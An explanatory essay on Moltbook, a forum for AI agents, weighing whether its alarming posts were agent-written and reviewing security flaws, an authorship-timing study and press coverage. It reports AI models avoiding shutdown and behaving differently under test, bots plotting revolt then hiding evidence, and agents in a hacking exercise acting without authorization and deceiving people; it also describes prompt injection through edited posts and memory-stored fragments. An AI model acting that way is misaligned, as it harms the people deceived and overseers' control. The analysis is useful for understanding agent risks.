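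The more persuasive reply is that the agents talked a great deal and did very little. Alexander himself concluded this after exploring the site at length. He wrote that Moltbook was "not too real yet" and was already "a graveyard of abandoned projects". Most projects won no support beyond the agent that started them, and a few drew promises of help from one or two others, with no lasting effect. In his example, the barbarian would be real if he could gather a horde, but he can't. Alexander attributed these failures to the limited length of the tasks that the models could manage. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person four hours, which is enough time to write a manifesto for a religion but not to run the religion.

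On this argument, imitation can turn into action but had not done so on Moltbook. Alexander expected that to change, because the length of task that agents could complete was doubling about every five months. He suspected that more capable agents' pretend plotting would become real unless their safety training made them stop at the point of doing harm, and he did not know whether the training would do that.

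Freddie deBoer went further, writing that there is "no thinking, only algorithmic pattern-matching and probabilistic token generation". He may be right about what goes on inside a model, but a pattern-matching program can still do harm, such as emptying a bank account it has access to.

### What would count as a counterexample

Alexander said he would change his mind if posts had real causes and real effects. For example, an agent might complain on Moltbook that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site, and the next day its owner might let it choose between that work and running an online shop. If the complaint makes the agent more likely to choose the shop, the complaint reflected something real about the agent. Similarly, an agents' religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath would have a real effect if it held up programmers' work one day a week.

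He also said that even a small strike by agents would move him towards considering Moltbook "interestingly 'real'". An agent called ClaudeAlliance had proposed one for 1 March, in which agents would switch to free, open-source models for 24 hours to deprive companies that sell access to models of business. Two other agents had offered to join when he wrote on 2 February. By his own standard, the strike would have to involve agents whose owners had not told them to take part.

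Sceptics were less specific. The blogger at brennan.day came closest, by looking for anything surprising that an agent did on its own. An action that no person requested should count against Heaven's claim that agents do only what they are prompted to do. But if "prompted" covers everything an agent reads, including other agents' posts, no action could count against the claim, because a model always responds to some text.

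Muldowney and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because they call behaviour emergent only if the system's components and inner workings cannot explain it. Every program's behaviour can be explained that way, so even a well-organised strike by agents would not qualify. Nothing agents might do on a forum could disprove DeBoer's claim that models do not think, either.

Mollick, Read and Willison's claim that hostile talk comes from the setting is easier to test. If they are right, an agent that wrote a manifesto on Moltbook should be no more dangerous at its ordinary work than one that wrote about memory files. A researcher could give both kinds of agent the same jobs and the same chances to do damage, without showing them any manifestos. If the manifesto writers did more harm, the posts would be more than fiction. If a large trial found no difference, people who saw the posts as a preview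 of revolt would have to stop treating hostile talk as a predictor of harmful behavior. Moltbook's public archive can't settle this, because it records only what agents posted, not what they did for their owners between visits.

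## The view that the posts were unreliable but the warning was real

Harlan Stewart, who publicly debunked three of the most viral Moltbook screenshots, is on the communications staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which warns of human extinction from AI. In a post on X that Live Science quotes, he wrote that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake", citing the two posts linked to marketers of messaging apps.

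Stewart was one of several commentators who shared the sceptics' doubts about the posts but still thought the episode pointed to a real danger. Stewart, Scott Alexander, Jack Clark and Casey Newton worried mostly about more capable agents in the future, while Gary Marcus and a number of security researchers worried about software that people had already installed.

### Why Stewart debunked the screenshots

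Stewart believes that AI systems can scheme, meaning that they pursue aims they hide from people. In The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, he called scheming "a real thing that we should care about" and said it could go further than anything seen so far. He pointed to research in which OpenAI's models tried to avoid shutdown and Anthropic's models seemed to behave differently when they recognised a test. He objected to Moltbook because it was "not a very clean experiment". Unlike researchers, who know what instructions they gave a model when they test it for scheming, Moltbook's readers don't know what an agent's owner told it to write.

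Someone who expects real scheming also has a reason to expose false cases, since people who have been fooled by an advertisement may be slower to believe the next report. This may have been Stewart's motive, though he did not say so. He had little to lose by exposing false cases, because his belief had never depended on the screenshots.

He gave his main reason for concern to the Associated Press, in a report that Fox 21 carried as *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook*. He thought the forum probably held a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on subjects that people had chosen. But he said it was "not science fiction" that agents can carry out tasks on their own. He added that the AI industry openly aims to build agents that can do anything a human can do, only better, and is moving quickly towards that goal.

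Stewart could have made the same argument if Moltbook had never opened. Anyone can check the first point by installing an agent, and the second concerns what companies say they are building. The forum brought him an audience, but it added no new evidence for either point.

### Alexander's agent and the supposed rebel

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that his own agent's comments on Moltbook convinced him the site was "not trivially made-up". He also asked the agent whether it had meant what it wrote. It answered that the truth was probably a mixture, and that a post about the gap between sessions had seemed relevant because the agent was debugging files for him at the time.

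This test involved one agent, which wrote comments rather than manifestos. Alexander himself warned that a person might have initiated any particularly interesting post.

He still called Moltbook "the first large-scale experiment in AI society", partly because people could read it. He compared it with *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might develop. In that scenario, if a company's agents exchange packets of internal numbers that no human can interpret, they can plot with little risk of discovery. If they use something like an office chat, people can watch how they behave and correct them early. On Moltbook, agents wrote in ordinary human languages on a public website.

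The best-known supposed rebel on the site was eudaemon_0, the agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging. Alexander found that the agent's owner had built the app it recommended. In his second essay he called this "less a story about AI rebellion than one about excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control as well.

This kind of loyalty can also cause trouble. Alexander found another agent that offered other agents a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its owner's product, and at least one seemed to have done so and been paid. A fraudster could use the same arrangement to have agents praise a scam, and every agent involved would be doing what its owner wanted.

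Alexander estimated that Moltbook was about 95% fake and imagined that share falling to 90%, then 80% and eventually zero as agents improved. He thought it more likely that someone at a leading AI company would get scared first and either cut off OpenClaw's access to the company's models or retrain Claude not to play such games. He half hoped this wouldn't happen. If AIs were going to behave strangely, he wanted people to see it while the AIs were still "silly lobster-Redditors that can be shut down easily".

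### Clark's ecology and Newton's five readings

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude models ran many of the agents. In *Into the mist*, Clark (2026) called Moltbook the first "agent ecology" to combine large numbers of agents with the disorder of the real world. He seems to have used "ecology" to mean a population of agents that have different owners and purposes and share a space none of them controls. He compared Moltbook to a demonstration by the Wright brothers, saying that earlier experiments had connected tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while Moltbook connected tens of thousands.

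The number is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' count of active agents. Clark had less evidence for describing the conversation as driven by agents "rather than people". On the day his essay appeared, the security firm Wiz reported that the site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person with a script.

Clark expected much of the internet to become like Moltbook, full of agents trading and talking in ways that people can't follow. Clark, whose company sells the models that such agents would run on, proposed sending in more agents to translate for their owners. He recognized that these translators would spend their time among other agents and might come to side with them.

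Newton, in Platformer, thought no single interpretation of Moltbook was enough and offered five. He called it a security nightmare, a confirmation of how bots were already known to behave, the start of an agent economy, a faster repeat of social networks' moderation problems, and a preview of a science-fiction future.

He relied on earlier experiments for the second of these. In 2023, researchers from Stanford and Google placed 25 agents in a simulated town called Smallville, where some social life developed, though the agents needed a lot of prompting. A year later, in a project called Act I, bots in a group conversation tried to stage a revolution, then backed out and tried to hide the evidence. If agents had already done this in front of researchers, a bot's call for revolution on Moltbook was not surprising, and a fake one did not disprove the earlier case.

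The economic reading holds only if agents really act. Newton listed a website that agents had built for their church, a car purchase that an agent had negotiated and a forum where bots reported faults in Moltbook, but conceded that some of these claims were impossible to verify. His point about moderation applies no matter who wrote the posts. Moltbook was trying to keep out people rather than bots, but it had the same spam and false identities as other social networks. It also gave criminals a way to install malware on users' own machines, which Newton thought no mainstream network had done.

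The fifth reading was about how it feels to watch machines discuss what to do about humans. Newton said Moltbook offers that experience to readers who are "willing to suspend [their] disbelief", so he was treating it as a kind of rehearsal.

### The danger in the software

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims made for language models, wrote mainly about the software underlying the forum. He said in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once* that he was "most worried about" security and privacy. He had warned the US Senate in May 2023 about AutoGPT, an earlier program that let a language model write code and use the internet. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops, and people soon lost patience with it. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told Marcus that OpenClaw was "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences".

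Ordinary devices protect people by keeping apps separate. On an iPhone, for example, a game can't read a banking app's data. These barriers don't apply to OpenClaw, because it operates as the user, with the user's files, passwords and accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) adds that rival assistants such as Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can do many of the same things, but OpenClaw is designed to act without waiting for a command. Marcus told his readers not to use it, and not to type a password on a friend's computer that had it installed.

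Moltbook made this worse by feeding strangers' text to these agents all day. Gal Nagli of Wiz found that anyone could edit posts on the site as well as read its private data. In Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, he rates the editing as the greater risk. Someone who can rewrite a popular post can give instructions to every agent that reads it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, one assessment flagged 506 attempts to plant such instructions in the site's first 72 hours.

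OpenClaw's memory lets an attacker spread an attack over time. Newton quotes researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, who pointed out that an agent can save fragments of an attack that look harmless separately and assemble them later. On Monday, the bookkeeper's agent might save what looks like a tip about naming files. On Thursday, it might save the missing half from another post. The bookkeeper would see nothing wrong on either day, but the two notes would combine into an instruction to send the client list to a stranger.

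The attacks people found were often petty. Marcus (2026) gives the example of a post that read "Hello all! happy to be here" and contained a hidden request for upvotes. A more serious case involved skills, the add-ons that teach an OpenClaw agent new tasks. Fortune reports that 14 fake skills, disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools, appeared within days on the site where owners download them, and that they infected computers.

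### Did talk of revolt hide the security problem?

Some writers argued that fear of an uprising had drawn attention away from these risks. HackerNoon said outright that hype about AI distracts people from what matters in new technology, and cited the entrepreneur Lewis Z Liu on security as the overlooked risk. BGR told readers in the headline of *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* to worry "for a different reason". Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, described the security failure as more serious than the discovery that people were running most of the bots.

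Marcus and Nagli themselves claimed less. Marcus said pranksters might have written the posts about private languages, but he did not accuse anyone of being distracted. Nagli's report does not discuss revolt, and he called enthusiasm for social networks of AIs "well-founded".

The cheerful greeting in Marcus's example supports the argument well. A reader who had learned from the headlines to look for hatred of humans would have missed the attack in that post and stopped at the purge manifesto, which, as reported, contained only threats. The worry about secret channels was equally misdirected. While people were asking what agents might say to each other in private, anyone who knew where to look could read the private messages agents had already sent.

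But 404 Media reported the open database on 31 January, the same day that screenshots of the manifesto were circulating. Karpathy had called the site a security nightmare the day before, in the post that mentioned Skynet. The excitement may even have helped expose the problem, since Nagli begins his account of why Moltbook caught Wiz's attention by saying that it had gone viral. A less popular forum with the same fault might have gone uninspected for much longer. Some writers said that ordinary readers came away worried about robots when they should have been worried about passwords, but they offered no evidence from readers.

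### Where the two warnings part

Marcus and Nagli would have had much less to worry about if Moltbook had been properly secured and every owner had run OpenClaw on a spare computer with nothing private on it. Stewart would have been almost as worried, because he expects trouble from far more capable agents. Most of his concern would have gone if AI had stopped improving in February 2026, but the bookkeeper's agent would still have emailed invoices to a stranger if prompted.

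They also disagree about where AI is going. Stewart thinks companies are making fast progress towards agents that outdo people at everything. Marcus expects agents to become one of the greatest time-savers in history, but he seriously doubts that language models can be the basis for them. Nagli hopes better AI will solve part of the problem, since a coding assistant could switch on a database's protections by default, but Stewart sees more capable assistants as a step towards the agents he fears.

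The two concerns overlap in places. Tech Policy Press concluded that harm can come from how agents interact even when no single model breaks a rule, which fits both.

Kahn described how a private language could develop without an attacker or a plot. In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls, and gave them no incentive to keep to English. The bots drifted into lines such as "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that one bot would take three items and leave the rest. They learned this through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and repeats what is rewarded. Kahn thought that future agents trained mostly this way and made to cooperate could well develop codes that people struggle to read. The Moltbook agents had learned mostly from human text, so he did not think their talk of secret languages was an early case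 of this.

### What they forecast and what happened

Complex quotes Li's conclusion that no viral episode on Moltbook came from a clearly autonomous agent. Stewart's and Marcus's warnings don't depend on that conclusion, or on whether a bot or a marketer wrote the manifesto. The posts therefore can't be evidence for the warnings, but the warnings still make predictions that could be wrong. Marcus would have been wrong if agents with broad access had turned out to be reliable and hard to trick. Stewart would be wrong if agents became much more capable and still did only what people wanted.

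Their February forecasts were mostly vague. Marcus called Moltbook "an accident waiting to happen" without saying how large an accident or by when, so a month without one could not prove him wrong. His more testable prediction was that OpenClaw would have "(slightly) more staying power" than AutoGPT, which people had largely forgotten within a year.

Marcus underestimated how much people wanted OpenClaw. OpenAI hired its creator in February, and in March Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the software "definitely the next ChatGPT", as *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026) reports. But Nvidia was also building free security services around OpenClaw to make large businesses comfortable with it, so the company evidently agreed with Marcus that the software was not safe enough as it stood.

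Newton expected Moltbook itself to fade. It had about 124,000 posts when he wrote, and Meta bought it five weeks later. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. A forum that grew this much had more staying power than Newton expected, though these totals don't measure how busy it still is. He also predicted that its dynamics would "return again and again" as agents improve, which is too vague to check.

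Clark phrased his forecasts as questions, asking what would happen once agents could pay each other and once they offered people money for tasks. He then wrote that "all of this" would happen unusually quickly. Alexander's second essay, published the same day, already described a small example of each. The agent that paid a dollar for reviews was spending money itself, and a new marketplace let agents hire people for jobs such as solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots, though nobody had joined it.

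Alexander's main forecast was that agents would gradually start to finish what they began. Counting posts doesn't test this. De Marzo and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook follows many of the statistical patterns of human forums, with a few posts drawing much of the attention and interest fading over time, but a forum can have those patterns even if its agents abandon every project within a day. His guess that a frightened company would pull back from OpenClaw looks doubtful for the industry as a whole, given what OpenAI and Nvidia did, though their decisions aren't evidence of what Anthropic decided.

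In November 2026 Montana's attorney general was leading a group of states in an investigation of Muse, an AI agent made by Meta. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) says the investigation concerns reports that Muse profiled users and showed them other people's bank balances. The investigation does not itself show that the reports are correct. If they are, the harm is close to what Marcus warned about, although it came from a large company's product and not from a hobbyist's program.

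The other event is closer to Stewart's concern. In July the UK's AI Security Institute set several models hacking exercises. In 19 of 122 tests, according to Straight Arrow's *What is ‘Social Engineering?’*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized action on the live internet. Some agents invented profiles and emails to persuade real people to let them edit real code, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The institute says no harm resulted. The test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards against hacking off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

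The agents had a task to finish, and they lied to people who were in the way. They had not declared any hatred of humans, and no outsider had tricked them, so better passwords would not have prevented this.

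## What was known about who wrote the posts, and when

Anyone writing about Moltbook in its first weekend had good reason to doubt that agents had written the alarming posts on their own, but little evidence about any particular post. By 3 February it was clear that a person could easily post as an agent. Li's first attempt to estimate how often people did so is dated 7 February, ten days after the site opened.

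### The first weekend

The earliest warnings, from Karpathy on 30 January and from Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, were general. Neither of them identified a fake.

By 2 February, when Live Science quoted him, Harlan Stewart had looked into "the 3 most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication". Two showed posts by agents linked to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps for AIs. The third showed a post that did not exist on Moltbook.

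The missing post is the stronger finding, since a screenshot of a post that never existed must be forged. The marketing links show a motive, because someone who sells private messaging for agents gains if agents seem to want it. But that person could have typed the post, told the agent what to write, or given it a personality that favoured the product. Stewart told The Verge that people seemed to have written or at least directed some of the viral posts, which leaves all three possibilities open.

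Stewart did not check the purge manifesto; his three screenshots were all about private communication. They are also weak evidence about ordinary posts on the site, because a marketer looking for attention will try to produce the kind of post that goes viral.

On 31 January 404 Media reported that an open database let anyone take control of Moltbook's agents and "post whatever they want". Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who tests systems for weaknesses, had found the fault. The database publicly exposed each agent's secret key, which works like a password and accompanies everything the agent posts. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media independently confirmed that the keys were accessible. From that day, reporters could know that a post under an agent's name might have come from someone unconnected to the agent or its owner.

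Wiz found the same fault independently and logged the repairs. It told Moltbook about the open database at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and by 23:29 the keys were no longer visible. At 00:31 on 1 February, Wiz found that outsiders could still rewrite any post, and showed this by replacing the text of a live post with a note about its test. Moltbook fixed this 13 minutes later. A genuine screenshot taken before that fix could therefore show words that the account's usual author never wrote, but Wiz did not report finding any post that an intruder had altered.

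### The reports of 2 and 3 February

Wiz reported on 2 February that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site did not limit how many agents a person could register, so anyone could add a million more with a short program. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

That is good evidence that the headline number of agents was inflated, but weaker evidence about who wrote the posts. Someone who registers 88 agents and leaves them on their timers has not told any of them what to say. Most registered agents also never posted. In the first version of his study, Li counted 22,020 agents that had posted or commented and 18,651 owner accounts. If those accounts cover the same agents, each owner had an average of about 1.2 agents that posted or commented.

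Wiz also found that a person could publish a post as an agent by sending the site a simple web request, as the marketer in the earlier example did. This did not depend on the open database, so the repairs of 1 February did not stop it. In a 6 February article (Fortune, 2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz still said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a post.

On 3 February two technology publications described people posing as bots. A Wired reporter did so and found it fairly easy with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*.

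The Verge described a more elaborate impersonation by O'Reilly. Owners claim an agent by posting a code phrase on social media. O'Reilly talked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, into posting the phrase from its own X account. This gave him control of a verified Moltbook account that appeared to belong to Grok, so even verification did not reliably show who controlled an account.

O'Reilly also suspected that people had scripted or written some of the most viral posts, but he had not investigated them. He told The Verge that the human share was "close to impossible to measure". Posts reach Moltbook through an API, a channel for messages between programs. The site receives only the finished text, in the same form whether a person or an AI agent produced it.

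The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how content spreads online, reached a similar conclusion after examining about 47,000 posts from the first three days. By Li's summary, it judged authorship "fundamentally ambiguous" and found that people could influence posts in several ways that the site's design could not prevent. Li objected that the institute had treated the difficulty of determining authorship as a conclusion rather than a problem to solve.

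### The post that Karpathy shared

Karpathy's screenshot showed a post calling for spaces where humans could not read agents' messages. There are at least three competing accounts of where the post came from.

MIT Technology Review gave the most definite account of who wrote the post. It reported that a person posing as a bot wrote it, so no language model produced the text. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) repeats this account.

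Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that eudaemon_0 was promoting its owner's messaging app, which is less definite evidence of who wrote the posts. An agent could have written every word, but its owner's business would explain why it chose the subject.

In the third account, Peter Girnus said on X that he had written the post himself in 20 minutes. Complex repeated this but cautioned that the post was fake "if what Girnus claims is true". Complex also calls the post a "manifesto", so readers could think Girnus claimed to have written the purge manifesto, which is a different text.

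The link to a messaging app has the best support, because Stewart found the same pattern in two viral posts about private communication and Alexander traced it for this agent. The link makes the post very poor evidence that agents wanted secrecy for themselves, but it does not establish that a person typed the post. Settling that would require the owner's instructions to the agent or a record of the program that sent the post.

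### The purge manifesto and its votes

Much less was known about the manifesto. It appeared under the account name "evil", but Stewart, Wiz and Li did not identify who was behind it. Live Science put the "total purge" in its headline without naming an author. Gaurav Sen, the head of the company InterviewReady, wrote on X that humans had generated the posts about "taking over humanity", crediting MIT Technology Review with the discovery. But the finding Business Today quotes from the magazine is about the post Karpathy shared.

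A reporter could have started, as Stewart did, with the owner's name on X, which Moltbook profiles displayed publicly. That might have led to a marketer or a prankster. But the name could not have proved who wrote the manifesto. Screenshots of it were already circulating on 31 January, when strangers could still access the agents' keys, so if the owner of "evil" had denied writing it, the denial could have been true.

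The reported vote counts are also uncertain. The highest figure, 111,380 upvotes, is about four times the number of agents that Zhang and colleagues found posting or commenting in the site's first nine days. Either many accounts that had not posted or commented voted for the manifesto, or some accounts voted repeatedly, which a known flaw allowed. Wiz also found that outsiders could access the table of votes, and it questioned the integrity of all votes and scores from that period. One account in its data, KingMolt, had a score of 502,223 but only 18 followers.

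Alexander noticed that posts seemed to have only one or two upvotes each, though he wasn't sure what he was seeing. Those counts are closer to the manifesto's score of 190 in Zhang and colleagues' archive than to the six-figure number.

### Li's test of posting times

Li tried to detect human involvement from timing alone. An agent on its heartbeat visits Moltbook at regular intervals, while a person gives it instructions at irregular times. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between each agent's posts, which is their standard deviation (roughly how far they tend to stray from their average) divided by the average gap.

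Suppose the bookkeeper's agent posts at gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.71 hours, so the standard deviation divided by the average is 0.18. Now suppose the student orders three posts in one evening and two the next morning, at gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 11 and 0.5 hours. The average is 3 hours and the standard deviation is about 4.62 hours, so the ratio is 1.54.

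Li counted an agent as autonomous if its score was below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it was above 1.0. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the second version of the study (18%) had the five posts needed for a score. Of those, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

An agent can post at irregular intervals without human involvement, because it doesn't have to post every time it visits. If it posts at random on a share *p* of its visits, its coefficient of variation approaches the square root of 1 − *p*, even if the visits themselves are perfectly regular. An agent that posts on half its visits will score about 0.71, which puts it in Li's middle group. To score below 0.5, it has to post on more than three visits in four. Irregular timing does suggest a human, since people sleep, get bored and come back, but Li's method could miss many agents that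 acted on their own and posted on only some of their visits.

Random skipping alone does not push the long-run value above 1.0, but interruptions can. The bookkeeper might close the laptop overnight or run out of credit with the model provider. The site was also down for about 44 hours. An agent with ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 would score 1.51, even if its owner had only restored its access. Li describes leaving out gaps shorter than one second but does not mention leaving out the gap caused by the outage. If that gap stayed in, some of the agents Li counted as human-influenced had simply posted both before and after the outage.

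Regular timing also doesn't prove that an agent acted independently. An agent whose personality file contains instructions to be hostile will still post on schedule, and a person could schedule handwritten posts every four hours. The measure is a clue to when a person intervened, but a much weaker one to who chose the subject or the words.

### Where six viral subjects began

Li also looked for the origins of six subjects that had made the news: consciousness, the lobster religion called Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion, hostility to humans, secret languages and talk of "my human". For each, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords and checked the posting times of the agent that wrote it. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent.

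The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular agents, and the first anti-human post came from an agent in the middle group. Li could not classify the agents that started the other two viral subjects by their timing, which leaves four cases. Only 15.3% of classified agents counted as autonomous, so four chosen at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time. The lack of autonomous agents among these four fits the idea that people started the viral subjects, but it would not be surprising even if people hadn't started them.

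For the anti-human posts, the agent in question scored 0.881, about what an agent would score if it woke on schedule and posted at random on a fifth to a quarter of its visits. The real agent's post went up at 01:01 UTC on 30 January. Li's keywords are so broad that the post may not have been hostile, and Li does not identify it as the purge manifesto.

Li nevertheless concluded that people had probably seeded the anti-human posts, because their share of all posts fell so sharply after the outage. Li reasoned that when every agent needed a new key, content that depended on people would disappear, while content that agents produced by themselves would persist. But even agents that had chosen their own subjects needed their owners' help to return. Of 629 regular agents that Li had classified as autonomous in the original data, 474 posted nothing in the days added for the second version. The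 fall in hostile posts could mean that pranksters had lost interest, or that owners had abandoned the agents that wrote them.

### How the two versions differ

The second version is dated 12 February, only five days after the first, and covers more than twice as many posts. Several results changed a good deal:

| | First version, 7 February | Second version, 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
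| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed to classify an agent | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Looked autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Looked human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Fall in the share of anti-human posts after the outage | 3.05-fold | 7.22-fold |
| Viral subjects judged likely to be human-seeded | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Li attributes the higher human-influenced share to the longer period and to measuring the timing of posts but not comments, which agents often write in reaction to something. The extra viral subject is hostility to humans. The timing of its first author had not changed, but Li added a rule that counted a subject as likely human-seeded if its share of posts more than halved after the outage.

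The second version also changed a less visible result that matters more for how far to trust the method. In the first version, timing agreed with other signs of human involvement. Owners with no followers on X, who might have opened an account just for Moltbook, were behind 18.3% of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the most irregular ones. Irregular agents also scored higher on a measure of human influence based on what their posts said. In the second version, Li found no significant link between timing and either ownership or content. Li takes this to mean that the three capture different kinds of human involvement. That may be right, but it leaves the timing measure without the support the first version claimed for it.

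The second version relies mainly on the outage instead. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that people hurried back to reconnect the agents they were directing. However, the 36.9% matches the first version's overall result. The second version's is 54.8%, which makes the difference smaller. Li also reports that 47.9% of agents active from 3 to 6 February looked autonomous, and explains that agents on timers came back before their owners did. The 87.7% and 47.9% figures cover different periods and could both be correct, but Li's explanations for them contradict each other.

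Li acknowledges having worked under extreme time pressure, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. Li also acknowledges a more basic limitation, which is that the study had no posts whose authorship was already known. Li proposes controlled experiments to fix this. Researchers could run their own agents on a similar forum, direct some and leave others alone, and see whether they can tell the two groups apart by timing.

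## How news reports handled doubts about authorship

On 6 February 2026 the Associated Press published an article by Huamani about Moltbook. Fox 21 and The Independent ran it under the headline "Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook". Fortune ran the same text under a headline in which agents "start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans".

Fortune reported in its headline that AI agents had founded a religion and were plotting against people, and that the technology industry was alarmed, but gave no hint that a person might have written the posts. The other headline mentioned that Moltbook was losing its appeal, but not what had made it famous. Someone who read only that headline might not know what the "skepticism" was about, since it could refer to whether the site would ever make money.

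Both groups came across the caveat about authorship at the start of the article. Huamani opens with a joke that no humans can join "unless you can hijack the site and roleplay as AI", which some people appeared to be doing. Two of the article's four sections are about whether the content is genuine and how people got onto the site. The article never uses the word "plot", and it reaches the subject of Fortune's headline only in the last section, where Huamani puts "overthrowing" in quotation marks and reports that experts think the panic is premature.

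News organisations that take AP's articles can write their own headlines, so Huamani probably did not choose the one Fortune used. But Fortune had already published arguments against such a headline. On 3 February Kahn, its AI editor, complained of "breathless headlines about the coming robot rebellion", and another Fortune article that day called the talk of exterminating humanity "largely fake".

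Kahn was not entirely fair either. One of the breathless headlines he quoted, from "one normally sober science website", matches the first half of Live Science's headline about a "total purge" of humanity, which continues "but some experts say it's a hoax". Unless Live Science added those words after Kahn read the headline, he cut the caveat.

### Where readers first met the doubt

Fifteen reports from Moltbook's first ten days or so differ widely in how soon they mention doubts about who wrote the posts. The sample is illustrative and leans towards English-language outlets and striking headlines, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the overall coverage left those doubts out.

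Some of the headlines were mild. *AI bots stir panic with posts criticizing humans* (2026), from the Jordanian outlet Roya News, reasonably described the complaints about "my human". CNN asked whether people should be scared in the headline of Gold and Guy's report, *What is Moltbook, the social networking site for AI bots*. The Economist also mentioned threats in the headline of *A social network for AI agents is full of introspection* (2026).

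Other headlines presented the plot as fact. Small (2026), in *‘We Are the New Gods’*, described the bots in Entrepreneur as "Plotting Against Humans". *“Evil” AI bots plot “total human extinction”* (Gwilliam, 2026) appeared on the entertainment site Dexerto, and *AI bots are plotting 'total human extinction'* (Davidson, 2026) appeared on Supercar Blondie, a site mostly about cars. In Hong Kong, The Standard reported that "anti-human messages" had caused concern.

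The table shows where each report first mentions that a person may have written or prompted posts. A remark that the bots were role-playing does not count, because a role-playing bot still wrote the post.

| Report | Date | First authorship caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Live Science | 2 February | Headline |
| Brown, Reason | 2 February | First sentence ("purportedly from an AI agent") |
| Huamani, AP | 6 February | Second sentence |
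| The Express Tribune, Pakistan | Early February | Third paragraph, on who runs the accounts |
| Gold and Guy, CNN | 3 February | 13th of 19 paragraphs |
| Landymore, Futurism | Early February | 9th of 11 paragraphs |
| Axios | 31 January | Near the end, under "Reality check" |
| We Got This Covered, citing The Sun | Early February | Last paragraph |
| The Economist | 5 February | Last paragraph, on scams only |
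| Roya News, Jordan | 2 February | Last sentence, and only a hint |
| New York Post | 31 January | None |
| Gwilliam, Dexerto | 2 February | None |
| Small, Entrepreneur | 2 February | None |
| Davidson, Supercar Blondie | 5 February | None |
| The Standard, Hong Kong | Early February | None |

Three reports raised the doubt at the top, seven raised it later or only in part, and five left it out.

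Some of these placements are judgement calls. The Express Tribune said it was unclear how many humans were behind the accounts, because one developer might control several agents. This doubt is more about the number of people involved than about who chose the words. Roya News mentioned users who thought the posts might be "organized satire" but did not say whose satire it would be. A stricter count would move both reports to the bottom group, which would then have seven.

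Timing explains little of the difference. Five of the fifteen reports appeared on 2 February, two days after 404 Media reported that anyone could take over an agent. Live Science and Brown quoted Harlan Stewart's findings about the viral screenshots, while Small and Gwilliam, writing the same day, mentioned neither the screenshots nor the open database. Timing is a better explanation for the New York Post, whose report came out on the same day as 404 Media's story.

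A reporter could also have found grounds for doubt without an expert's help. On 2 February, Tech Brew (2026) reported that many messages on the site had identical wording. It said this looked more like coordinated spam or "human nudging" than bots writing freely, and compared the site to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a man hidden inside.

Two of the reports that gave no caveat about authorship mentioned the security flaw. The Standard wrote that private data, including the agents' keys, could leak. Davidson explained that the leaked keys could have let "bad actors" hijack agents, and called this a more tangible risk than any manifesto. Neither report pointed out that someone with a key could have written the manifesto.

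The Economist had a similar gap. It reported that people were "pretending to be bots", but only in a passage about attempts to trick agents out of their cryptocurrency. Earlier in the article, it said that once an owner sends an agent to Moltbook, "what happens is up to the bots". A reader would reasonably conclude that humans wrote some of the scams but that bots wrote the call for extermination.

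In a report of 4 February, which WYSU (2026) carried, NPR said that people can prompt bots to say or do certain things. The next sentence began with "But" and introduced Roman Yampolskiy, who said people should think of agents as being like animals and foresaw bots starting criminal gangs. He was talking about what agents might do in future, not who wrote the posts, but the order of the sentences makes his warning sound like an answer to the doubt about authorship.

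Some reports denied human involvement. *Moltbook and the Rise of Networked AI Agents*, published in Small Wars Journal on 3 February 2026 for readers interested in military affairs, recommended two videos about agents that "generate unsettling themes without explicit human direction". Its examples included the complaint that "the humans are screenshotting us".

### Two kinds of reassurance

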